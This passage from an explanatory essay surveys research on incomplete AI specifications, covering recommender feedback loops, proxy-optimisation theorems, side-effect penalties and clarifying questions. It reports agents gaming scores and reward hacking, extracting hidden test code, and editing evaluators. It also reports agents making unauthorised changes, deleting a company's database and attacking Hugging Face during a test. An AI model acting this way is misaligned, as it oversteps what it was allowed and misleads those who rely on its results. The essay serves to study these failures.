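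Ensign and colleagues' remedy is to discard some of the crimes that patrols discover. If patrols go to A 90% of the time, the software should ignore 90% of the crimes they find there and only 10% of those they find in B. Suppose crime is equally common in both places and an officer finds a crime on one visit in ten. Over 100 daily visits, she finds nine crimes in A and one in B. Discarding leaves an average of 0.9 in each place, which correctly shows that crime is equally common in both. A police force could do this without access to the software's internals, since it only has to filter the input. With this change, the forecasts in the Oakland simulations fluctuated around the right split.

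This is a model and a simulation, with two neighbourhoods and no data except crime counts. It also leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, a forecast of crime in B may be self-defeating, and the police will find less there than the software predicted. PredPol's makers said they left out drug offences and arrests, so the program relied mainly on crimes that victims reported, and feedback should be weaker for those. In a randomised trial in Los Angeles, reported by Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues in 2018, the share of arrests from each ethnic group did not differ significantly between days when police followed the software and days when they followed an analyst. But Brantingham was a founder of the company, and a day-by-day comparison could not show the effect of years of feedback. The urn model is best treated as evidence that such feedback *can* overwhelm the facts, even if every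 officer records exactly what she sees.

### Do learning systems have a reason to change people?

The video service could lower its prediction error by making the user's evenings more alike. Ordinary retraining doesn't exploit this, because each round treats the latest data as fixed, but a different training method might. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) investigates when learning systems begin to benefit from changing their own data.

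They call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would improve the system's score. It is *revealed* if the system would learn that behaviour with enough training, and *hidden* otherwise. The system *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. For the video service, the incentive to forecast 22 is present but hidden, because retraining leads to 20. A developer might not know that the incentive exists until a change in the training method reveals it.

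Krueger and colleagues built two simple tests. In the first, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of 0, so the best prediction for both is 0. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first becomes easier to predict from the next round on. A program that does this accepts a larger error now in exchange for smaller errors later.

The second test is a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the present round and raises it by a full point in the next. The researchers told the program to maximize only its score in the present round, so it should never cooperate.

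Programs trained by ordinary methods passed both tests. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which developers use to find good settings automatically. It trains many copies at once, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and slightly varies their settings. With this addition, the programs often failed. The score they were trained on had not changed, but copies that happened to sacrifice a little early on did better later, so the selection step kept them.

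A program can also fail without any such selection. *Q-learning*, a standard method that estimates how good each action is, was supposed to ignore the future too, but in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. A program that mostly cooperates usually cooperated in the previous round, so it receives the extra point while it is cooperating again. It then attributes that point to its present action, although the previous action earned it.

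In a third experiment, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left. It is easy to make predictions for one type of user, but the site's owner presumably wanted a recommender that could predict what every type would like.

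The researchers built these effects into the simulation, so it can't show how easily real articles change real people. It does show that a training method can increase the change, but only when the recommender is fairly accurate. Below 60% accuracy, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training.

The researchers also tried moving each program to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it could not benefit from the changes it had made. This largely worked in the two simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

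A company that tries out several versions of its recommender and keeps the one with the best figures after three months is doing something like population-based training by hand. If one version happens to do well because its users' habits have become narrower, the company will keep it. Nobody there needs to know why it did better, and few companies would describe their recommender as having an incentive to manipulate anyone.

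### Experiments on real feeds

To find out whether this happens in practice, we need to know whether recommendations change people and whether systems have learned to change them because doing so improves the systems' scores. Field experiments have mostly addressed the first question.

Recommendations change what people consume. In a 2020 paper, David Holtz and colleagues described an experiment with about 900,000 Spotify users. Some were recommended podcasts based on the music they listened to, and others were recommended podcasts popular with people like them. The personal recommendations increased listening by about 29% but made each user's choice of podcasts about 12% less varied. Narrower listening is generally easier to predict, so this resembles the invented video service. But people may listen to fewer kinds of podcast because they have found the ones they like.

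Evidence about opinions is much more mixed:

| Experiment | What researchers changed | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 (Andrew Guess and colleagues, 2023) | Posts in order of time instead of the algorithm's order, for three months | None detected |
| Facebook, 2020 (Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) | About a third less content from like-minded sources, for three months | None detected |
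| A site resembling YouTube (Naijia Liu and colleagues, 2025) | Recommendations that leaned towards one side of an issue | Little or none |
| X, 2024 (Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, 2025) | More or less content hostile to the other party, for ten days | About two points on a 100-point scale of feeling towards the other party |
| X, 2023 (Germain Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) | The algorithm's feed switched on or off, for seven weeks | Some opinions moved to the right when it was switched on; no comparable change when it was switched off |

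The first three results are evidence against the idea that feeds easily change people's politics. The Facebook and Instagram experiments each had more than 20,000 participants, so they would probably have detected any effect that wasn't small. People who saw posts in chronological order spent much less time on the platforms, so the change to their feeds was large enough to notice.

But these experiments have limits. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta, which owns both platforms, had temporarily altered its usual algorithm around the 2020 election to reduce misinformation. The participants had also used the algorithm's feed for years before the researchers switched it off. This might matter because, in the last experiment in the table, Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow more conservative activists, and that they kept following them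 after it was switched off. If an algorithm's effects last like this, switching it off can't reveal what it did earlier. The same algorithm could also produce different data depending on what came before it, contrary to what Perdomo and colleagues assume.

None of these experiments tested whether a recommender had learned to change people because doing so increased its reward. Feeds on X could shift opinions just because they favour posts that attract clicks, and such posts come more often from one side. To test for an incentive, researchers would need to vary how a company trains its recommender and compare how much the users of each version changed. For example, they could reward one version for clicks in the next minute and another for visits over the next three months. Only the company could run or allow that experiment.

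In theory and in simulations, recommenders have an incentive to make people easier to predict. Feeds can have modest effects on people, but the field evidence doesn't show that this incentive causes them. The null results don't rule it out, because they concern political attitudes, which are relatively hard to change. Changing people's daily viewing habits would do more to improve a recommender's predictions.

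### When the standard moves as well

In all these cases, the standard of success stayed the same. The video service's goal was a low squared error throughout, however much it changed the user. Großmann describes a further possibility, which he calls *performative target shift*, in which an AI system influences the preferences and values by which people later judge it. In his example, people who spend a lot of time with AI systems may gradually accept that such systems should act on their own. A system that at first seemed to overstep its role might then seem well behaved, even though its behavior had not changed.

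Großmann argues this but has no measurements of it. It would be hard to measure, because satisfaction scores would rise whether the system had improved or its users had come to expect less. One precaution is to write down the standard before people start using the system, and later ask people who haven't used it to judge the system by that standard.

People's values also change for good reasons, and an AI system shouldn't prevent this. Krueger and colleagues point out in a footnote that a system with no incentive to change people's preferences is different from one with an incentive to keep them as they are. The second kind might hide a persuasive article from a reader to keep her from changing her mind.

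## What agents do with an incomplete specification

The invented video service could lower its error by making a user's evenings more alike, because its error measure left out what she wanted from those evenings. AI agents that carry out whole tasks, such as repairing a program or managing a calendar, work from instructions that leave out far more. When people give each other instructions, they expect whatever they don't mention to stay roughly as it was. An agent that only tries to raise a score has no reason to leave those things alone, and using them up may raise its score.

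### How an omission turns into a loss

In an invented example, a park has ten hours of gardeners' time a day. The gardeners spend x hours mowing and y hours watering the trees, and the value of their work to visitors is ln x + ln y. Each extra hour on a job therefore adds less value than the one before, and almost completely neglecting either job greatly reduces the total. The manager has a software agent draw up the rota and tells it only to raise x.

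| Mowing (x, the agent's score) | Watering (y) | True value (ln x + ln y) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.04 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

If the rota starts at 2 hours of mowing and 8 of watering, the agent improves the park until it reaches 5 and 5. After that, every change does harm. Moving a small amount of time, δ, from watering to mowing changes the true value by about

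δ(1/x − 1/y).

This is zero at 5 and 5, a loss of 0.89δ at 9 and 1, and a loss of 9.9δ at 9.9 and 0.1. The agent's score rises by δ every time, so a manager who watches only the score will think the rota keeps getting better.

Watering the trees adds nothing to the score, and the gardeners could raise the score by spending the same hours mowing. The agent therefore scores highest by treating the trees as worthless, even though the manager never told it that they were.

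Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this result. In their model, people value L attributes of the world, and the agent's objective is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what they really want. They assume that:

- the true value rises with every attribute
- all the attributes draw on a shared limit, so once the agent reaches it, raising one means lowering another
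- each attribute has a minimum
- the proxy depends on fewer than L attributes, and rises with each of those
- the agent keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can get.

Their first theorem is that if the agent settles in some final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy, so the agent would not yet have settled.

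This doesn't yet show that anybody is worse off. If the value of the park were x + y, it would stay at 10 however the agent divided the hours. The main theorem gives the exact condition for a loss. As long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough, raising the proxy will eventually push the true value below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy leaves out. This holds if and only if, for every level of true value, the possible states at or above it form a *compact* set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Loosely, going far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad.

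The result also depends on how far watering can fall. In the park, the true value drops below zero only if watering can fall below about 0.1 hours. If a contract guaranteed the trees an hour of water a day, the value could never drop below 2.20.

The park's agent wastes nothing, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider agents that might. Such an agent could give up five hours of watering to gain a minute of mowing, since the trade still raises the score. They prove that if people can't rule out that an agent will waste resources this way, the only way to be sure of losing nothing is to switch it off immediately.

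### When an omission does no harm

These assumptions are often false. If the mowers and the waterers are separate crews who can't do each other's work, they don't share a resource, so the agent can raise x to the mowers' limit without taking time from watering the trees.

The proxy may also stop increasing beyond some point. An agent told to schedule six hours of mowing can stop at six, where the true value is 3.18, only slightly below the maximum.

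Weak optimisation can be harmless or helpful. An agent that starts at 2 and 8 and runs out of time at 5 and 5 has done what the manager would have wanted. Großmann cites experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues (2023) in which optimising a proxy harder first improved the results people cared about and then made them worse. So an incomplete instruction that has worked for years may fail when a more capable agent follows it.

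Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can benefit if the agent leaves the attributes omitted from its objective unchanged, or if people keep updating that objective. Several proposed remedies are meant to create these conditions.

Even a limited goal can cause harm if it requires a scarce resource. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Schneier and Raghavan describe an agent that got somebody into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. The user wanted only one place, but the number of places was fixed, and the request didn't mention the people who already had one.

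### Side effects, gaming and altered checks

Suppose somebody asks an agent to repair a program that calculates delivery charges, and 20 automatic tests compare the program's answers with the correct charges. The agent could go wrong in at least three ways:

| What the agent does | Does the program work? | What would reveal the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| *Side effect*: repairs the program, but deletes a colleague's files to free disk space | Yes | Checking what else changed |
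| *Specification gaming*: makes the program recognise the 20 test orders and return stored answers | No | Trying new orders |
| *Altering the check*: edits the tests so that they accept any charge | No | Running an untouched copy of the tests |

Smith's very cold plastic bag, which met his contract for a refrigerator, would be a case of gaming.

More tests would make gaming harder, since the agent would have to store more answers, but they wouldn't protect the colleague's files. People can stop the agent from altering the tests, without improving the specification, by keeping them where it can't write to them. This is worth doing, since agents manipulated the evaluator in about half of the episodes in a benchmark by Atinafu and Cohen, according to *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026).

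Outside the laboratory, most of the evidence is single incidents. Schneier and Raghavan mention one from April 2026, in which an agent ran into a problem during a routine task and deleted a company's database and all its backups. Such cases show that side effects can be serious, but finding out how common they are also requires counting the tasks that went well.

### Doing the task and something extra

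*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures side effects in 201 simulated office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised, and a program compared this list with what the agent had changed. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage. An agent that also comments on the internal ticket for the outage has exceeded the request, even if its reply is perfect.

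The researchers ran 11 models on every task, for a total of 2,211 runs. The agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. In about half of the runs with unauthorised changes, the effects reached people outside the simulated workplace. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate, 5.5%, and Qwen 3.5 Plus the highest, 25.9%, although the two met the user's goal about equally often.

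Agents made unauthorised changes about twice as often when the item was part of a series or thread, or had related items in another tool, as when it stood alone. Someone who asks an assistant to cancel one meeting in a weekly series is unlikely to add that the others should go ahead.

Much of the total comes from 45 ambiguous tasks. For example, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two with that title. The researchers had told the agents to ask a question if a request was ambiguous. In 38.8% of runs on these tasks, the agents changed something without asking.

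The ambiguous tasks also inflate the figure of 12.8%, because they have no goal to check and automatically count as successful. In the other tasks, 4.1% of the runs that met the goal included an unauthorised change. At that rate, an assistant that successfully handled 50 requests a day would make unauthorised changes in about two of them. But the researchers designed every task as a trap, so the rate in ordinary office work is probably lower. They also measured authorisation rather than harm, and some users would welcome the extra comment on the ticket.

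### A shortcut that agents could have ignored

Prasad and colleagues tested for gaming by planting shortcuts in data. In one task, an agent writes a program that predicts a number from 50 measurements. Each record comes from a source, such as a device, and each source's numbers run somewhat higher or lower than the measurements suggest. The training data and the public test contain the same sources, so a program can do very well on the test by looking up a source's earlier numbers. This doesn't work for sources missing from the training data. The researchers compared scores on the public test with scores on withheld data from new sources.

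Seven agents attempted this task and two others. AI judges classified 57.1% of the runs as *reward hacking*, the usual machine learning term for gaming a score. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which recorded no experiments in many runs, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

In half of the runs, the researchers asked only for a better public score. A human data scientist given the same instruction might also look up the earlier numbers, so it is debatable whether all of these runs were gaming. The other half are more informative because the researchers added a rule against such shortcuts. The rate was still 54.0%, compared with 60.2% without the rule. GPT-5.4 accounts for most of the difference, as its rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%. Four of the seven agents showed no significant change.

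### Eleven hours or 270

Gaming also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic software.

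METR counts it as cheating if a model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores such attempts:

| How METR scores cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
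|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (it discards the attempts) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

An invented example shows why the gap is so large. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the testers discard those attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so these tasks are beyond the horizon under the first rule, exactly on it under the second and within it under the third.

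The best rule for scoring cheating depends on what somebody wants to know. A customer who needs working software should count it as failure. But this may understate the model's skill, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating. Discarding the attempts seems fairer, but in Sol's case it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

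All three numbers also depend on how much cheating METR detected. METR found it reassuring that Sol cheated fairly openly, and warns that a future model that seems to cheat much less may have learned to avoid detection. (OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.)

### Tests that reject correct work

Even a perfect cheating detector would not help if the tests were wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a popular benchmark made from real problems in open-source software. A model receives the code and a description of the problem, and hidden tests check its repair. OpenAI chose 138 problems, out of 500, that its o3 model had not solved consistently, and had at least six engineers review each one. It found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems.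 Even if the other 362 are sound, that is 16% of the whole benchmark.

Most of the faulty tests could reject correct work. One problem is to make a diagram tool read the type hints in Python code. The tests require a function called `get_annotation`, but that name doesn't appear in the description, so a correct solution fails if its author chose another name. In another case, the description covers one fault in a mathematical function, but the tests check for repairs to three faults.

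A model can pass such a test if it has already seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required an `edit_only` parameter that wasn't explicitly requested in the description, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software version that had introduced the parameter. Passing the benchmark on such problems depends more on remembering the original repair than on the ability to write a good one.

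OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, to developers, but later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, and others are so weak that an incomplete repair can pass.

By then, the best models were passing 80.3% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can account for at most 70 of those 80 percentage points, so those models must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Weak tests, memory, lucky guesses and copying could each explain part of this. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

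OpenAI sells some of the models that these benchmarks score, so independent evidence is useful. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, audited the whole set and found that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable or had overly narrow tests. That range doesn't conflict with OpenAI's estimate, which also includes tests that are too weak.

OpenAI traces these faults to how people wrote the original material. Programmers often discuss a problem at length before they agree on a fix, then write tests to check that particular fix rather than to define what every correct solution must do. Someone who receives only the description misses that discussion, much as a reader of Xerox's repair manual missed the technicians' stories.

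### Missing words or training?

In *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (Schneier on Security), Schneier and Raghavan blame agents' failures on the gap between what people ask for and what they mean, and propose measuring that gap with a "genie coefficient". For example, a friend you ask to get you coffee knows without being told not to bring you raw beans or snatch a cup from a stranger. Schneier and Raghavan think AI can't yet understand such unstated context.

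Language models can supply a great deal of unstated context. Any current chatbot can explain why someone who asks for a cup of coffee doesn't want a stolen one. In most of the runs that their judges classified as gaming, Prasad and colleagues found signs that the agent had recognised the problem. The share was between 88% and 100% for six of the seven agents. According to a METR investigation that Großmann cites, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test in July 2026 attacked another company, Hugging Face, and continued after recognising that this was not intended.

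If the agents already know what people want, the cause may be their training. Gui (2026) argues in *Coding or Cheating?* that coding models learn to look for answers in training environments that accidentally contain them. A developer rewards the model whenever its code passes the tests, so a model that finds the answer gets the same reward as one that works it out. Gui reports that models rarely look for the answer on easy problems, and typically try an honest solution first and look only when that stalls. Prasad and colleagues' results partly agree with this. The overall rate of gaming fell from 70.7% with 100 records to 47.9% with 100,000, perhaps because more data made the honest method easier, but the task with shared sources didn't follow this pattern.

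Gui's explanation is still an inference from how finished models behave. To test it properly, a developer would have to train the same model with and without such leaks and compare the results.

Missing instructions seem to be only part of the problem, since adding them helps a lot with some models and tasks and hardly at all with others. The rule that Prasad and colleagues added reduced gaming by only about six percentage points on average, and the office agents often failed to ask about ambiguous requests even though the researchers had told them to. However, Ghosh (2026) found in *Truthgate* that one sentence forbidding a particular kind of cheating reduced it from 22 to 1 of 60 tasks for Claude Sonnet 5.5. METR also thinks that the exact wording of a task can affect how often models cheat.

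The objection therefore seems largely right about gaming, but it is weaker for side effects. An agent with two emails called "Q3 Plan" can't work out from general knowledge which one the user wants. Only the user knows that, so the agent has to ask.

Even if training is to blame, the specification is still incomplete. The developer's reward requires the hidden tests to pass but doesn't require the model to solve the problem honestly, and the user can't see or correct that omission. The theorem may not apply strictly, since it isn't obvious that honesty and passing tests draw on a shared resource. But on a hard problem, an honest solution takes more work than a shortcut and earns the same reward.

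A developer who has fixed the training will want to know whether the agent now takes account of what its instructions omit, or only behaves well in the situations they have tested. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove that observing an agent can only partly answer this kind of question. They give the example of a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. On the patients it has seen, A succeeds 40% of the time and B 60%, so the system chooses B. The doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a drug that changes their blood pressure.

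Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the disease that fit everything observed so far. In one, A would work for 20% of the new patients and B for 80%, so a system using it would keep choosing B. In the other, A would work for 80% and B for 40%, so the system would switch to A. The doctors can't tell which model the system uses from its past choices, however many they have recorded.

Observers can sometimes rule out some of the choices an agent might make under new conditions, especially if those conditions were already common in the cases they watched. Testers who want to know how an agent treats something its instructions omit should therefore include cases where sacrificing that thing would raise the agent's score. A trial in which the park's mowers and waterers can't do each other's work wouldn't help, because the agent couldn't take time away from the trees.

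## Ways for an agent to handle what its instructions omit

The software agent that drew up the park's rota could have found out whether the trees needed water by asking the manager. It could also have inferred from the existing rota that somebody wanted the trees watered, or left alone every job its instructions didn't mention. Researchers have tried to build agents that do each of these things. People can also give agents longer instructions, or rely on outside rules and institutions to fill the gaps, as they do with human workers.

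### Treating a goal as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a robot should treat its written goal as evidence of what the designer wanted, not as a definition of it. In their example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She writes the goal with maps of grass and dirt in mind, and it works on them. But the goal doesn't cover lava, so a robot that takes the goal literally may drive across any lava it comes to.

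With inverse reward design, the robot starts from a set of goals that Alice might have intended. For each one, it calculates how likely she would have been to write the goal she wrote:

P(written goal | intended goal) ∝ exp(βV)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". V is how well the robot would achieve the intended goal on Alice's maps if it followed the written goal. β is how good the robot assumes Alice is at writing goals.

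Suppose Alice chose between two goals, one that penalises grass and one that rewards it, and wrote the first. If she dislikes grass, suppose the route that goal produces is worth 3 to her and the route the other produces is worth 1. With β = 1, the probability that she would write the first goal is e³/(e³ + e¹), or 88%. If she likes grass, the values are reversed and the probability is 12%. So her choice is strong evidence that she dislikes grass. But her maps contain no lava, so a goal that penalises lava and one that ignores it lead to the same route. She was equally likely to write either, whatever she thinks of lava, so the fact that she didn't mention it isn't evidence of whether she dislikes it.

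Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to crossing lava being worth −10, 0 or +10. The average is 0, so a robot that maximises the average will cross whenever this saves time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot plan for the worst case, so it goes round the lava.

They tested this on simulated maps with 5% lava. Their robot avoided lava much better than one that took the goal literally, even when their robot had only 50 raw measurements of each square and no label for lava. Every method did worse when software first classified each square as one of the terrains Alice had thought of, because the software could mistake lava for the target before the robot made a plan.

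The method also makes robots avoid unfamiliar things that are good. If the new terrain were a giant pot of gold, the robot would still go around it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask the designer follow-up questions, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops a way to choose which questions to ask.

The robot must also know which situations the designer had in mind. Alice's maps record these, but someone who types "clear out my old files" to an AI assistant leaves no such record.

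### Keeping other goals within reach

Another approach is to discourage an agent from changing much beyond its task. Alexander Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, call their version *attainable utility preservation*. If a robot breaks a factory machine, almost any goal that involves the machine becomes harder to achieve. An agent that stays able to pursue many different goals will probably also stay able to pursue the one its designers meant to give it, so the designers can still correct a mistake in its instructions.

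The designers give the agent some extra goals, which can be random, and reduce its reward R for taking action a in state s:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do at extra goal i after taking the action, and ∅ means doing nothing. The designers choose λ, the weight of the penalty.

In one of the test worlds, the quickest route to the goal pushes a crate into a corner, where it gets stuck. Suppose (the numbers are invented) there are two extra goals, only one of which needs the crate, and the agent could score 10 on each if it did nothing. Pushing the crate into the corner reduces the score for the goal that needs it to 0. With λ at 0.67, the penalty is 0.67 × 10/20, or about 0.34. A longer route might leave the crate movable and change each score by only 1, for a penalty of about 0.07. The agent will take the longer route unless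 the delay reduces its reward by more than 0.27.

Turner and colleagues tested agents in five small worlds like this. Their agent achieved the best outcome in all five, and an ordinary learning agent in two. A later study, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used a much larger game in which coloured cells grow and die. The agent's reward ignored some fragile green patterns, and the researchers measured how much it damaged them:

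| Task | Damage, compared with an ordinary agent | Reward, compared with an ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 39% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

One extra goal was enough for these results, and the designers had not picked it by hand. But λ has to be set correctly. In the larger game, the agent stopped moving altogether when the researchers set λ too high. In the small worlds, reaching the goal ended the run, so the agent could no longer achieve anything else and the fraction in the formula was 1. Finishing was therefore worth 1 − λ, and an agent with λ above 1 never finished.

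The penalty can also discourage an agent from preventing damage. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. A version of the method that looks several steps ahead compares each action with doing nothing from then on. If the agent opened the door and then did nothing, the vase would break, so the agent is penalized for the vase as soon as it opens the door. Closing the door afterwards doesn't cancel that penalty and, by the formula, adds another, because saving the vase also changes what the agent could do later.

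Designers could instead compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The agent could then close the door without a penalty, but the same comparison can lead an agent to undo its own work. In another example, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. After collecting the reward, it puts the vase back on the belt to avoid a penalty, since the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. Lindner and colleagues conclude that designers still need a comparison that permits closing the door but not putting the vase back.

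They also point out that doing nothing isn't always safe, for example if the agent is driving on a motorway. And a simple penalty on the amount of change ignores whether the change is bad. If designers penalise a chemical plant's agent for each kilogram of waste, the agent may choose a process that makes a little poison over one that makes a lot of oxygen.

I think office agents pose a more basic difficulty. The formula measures what the agent could still achieve, not what happens to other people. An agent that forwards a confidential plan to the wrong customer can still do nearly everything it could before, so the penalty might be tiny. It would be simpler to shape the agent's environment, as the owner of the rug did, by storing confidential files where the agent can't open them.

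### Do agents ask?

An agent that asks its user doesn't need to guess, but it first has to notice that something is missing. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, tested this by deleting information from tasks that agents could usually do. A language model played the user and answered only questions about the deleted parts. These are the results for 100 tasks that involved various software tools:

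| Model | Runs in which it asked | Tasks solved without a user to ask | Tasks solved with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% |

A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. With full instructions, these models solved between 87% and 100% of the tasks, so asking recovered between 43% and 67% of what they had lost. On software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and didn't improve, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

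How often a model asks depends heavily on how researchers set up the test. On tasks from a simulated company, Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs, Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports 52%, 23% and 0% for the same models on underspecified tasks from the same collection. When models did ask, they were on average nearly halfway through the task and may already have done part of it wrongly.

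One reason for such differences may be the *harness*, the software that manages an agent's tools and controls what information the model sees. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger test with newer models, combined five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with four harnesses. How often agents asked varied more between harnesses than between models.

Huang and colleagues gave the agents 48 tasks with full instructions, and again with the goal, context or constraints vague or missing. Unclear goals reduced the share of completed tasks by 57 percentage points, though some of these agents had stopped to ask and the researchers didn't answer. Unclear constraints reduced completion by only 2 points, but the share of runs that kept to the constraints fell by 73 points.

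The effect is large, but it would probably be smaller in ordinary work, because the researchers had planted tools that broke the rules. They also estimated that answering the agents' questions would have let the agents finish much of the unfinished work but prevented few of the violations. This makes sense, because an agent needs to know which file to use to finish a report, but doesn't need to know that the file is confidential.

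Researchers disagree about whether vague instructions are worse than missing ones. Pu and colleagues found that phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, whereas an omission may prompt a question. Huang and colleagues found that omissions did more harm on average, but their agents got no replies. When the researchers adjusted for the likely effect of answers, missing goals did less harm than vague ones. If somebody is available to answer questions, a user who doesn't know which file is right may therefore do better to leave the file out than to write "the usual file".

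### What a question costs

Answering questions takes time and attention, and the agent may have to stop while it waits. Pu and colleagues varied how they described the user to Sonnet 4.5, and counted its questions over 300 runs:

| Description of the user | Questions | Gain in partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy | 124 | 16.7 points |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
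| Waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

The first 124 questions helped the most. With no description of the user, 62 more questions added 6.6 points, but the next 80 added only 2.3.

In the simplest case, an agent should ask if

p × L > c,

where p is the chance that its best guess is wrong, L is the loss if so, and c is the cost of asking. Suppose the agent has to forward one of two emails called "Q3 Plan", a mistake takes ten minutes to put right, and answering a question takes one minute. If the agent has no idea which email is meant, p is 0.5, the expected loss is five minutes, and it should ask. If it is 95% sure, the expected loss is half a minute and it should go ahead. But if the wrong email contains something the recipient mustn't see, even 95% may not be enough.

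This rule doesn't help if the agent's estimate of p is wrong. An agent that has never heard of a rule about confidential files will put the chance of breaking it close to zero, so it won't ask.

An agent that asks many questions may still ask poor ones. According to a language model that judged the questions, Gemini models tended to ask too little, and GPT-5.2 asked needless questions in 38% of the runs in which it asked anything. The most common fault overall was combining several questions into one. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, also examines whether users can answer the questions, since asking for a technical detail that the user has never heard of doesn't help the agent.

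Telling a model to ask more may not be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that models given only prompts, without training, either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They propose training with two rewards. One measures how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, which encourages useful questions. The other depends on whether the request was ambiguous, which discourages unnecessary questions. Developers can calculate these rewards only if someone has labelled the ambiguous requests and supplied the correct answers.

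An agent can also ask too late. In an example from *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), an agent tries a tool without a detail it needs and asks for the detail only after the attempt fails. Trying first is fine for looking up a flight, but not for deleting a database.

### Giving agents the whole procedure

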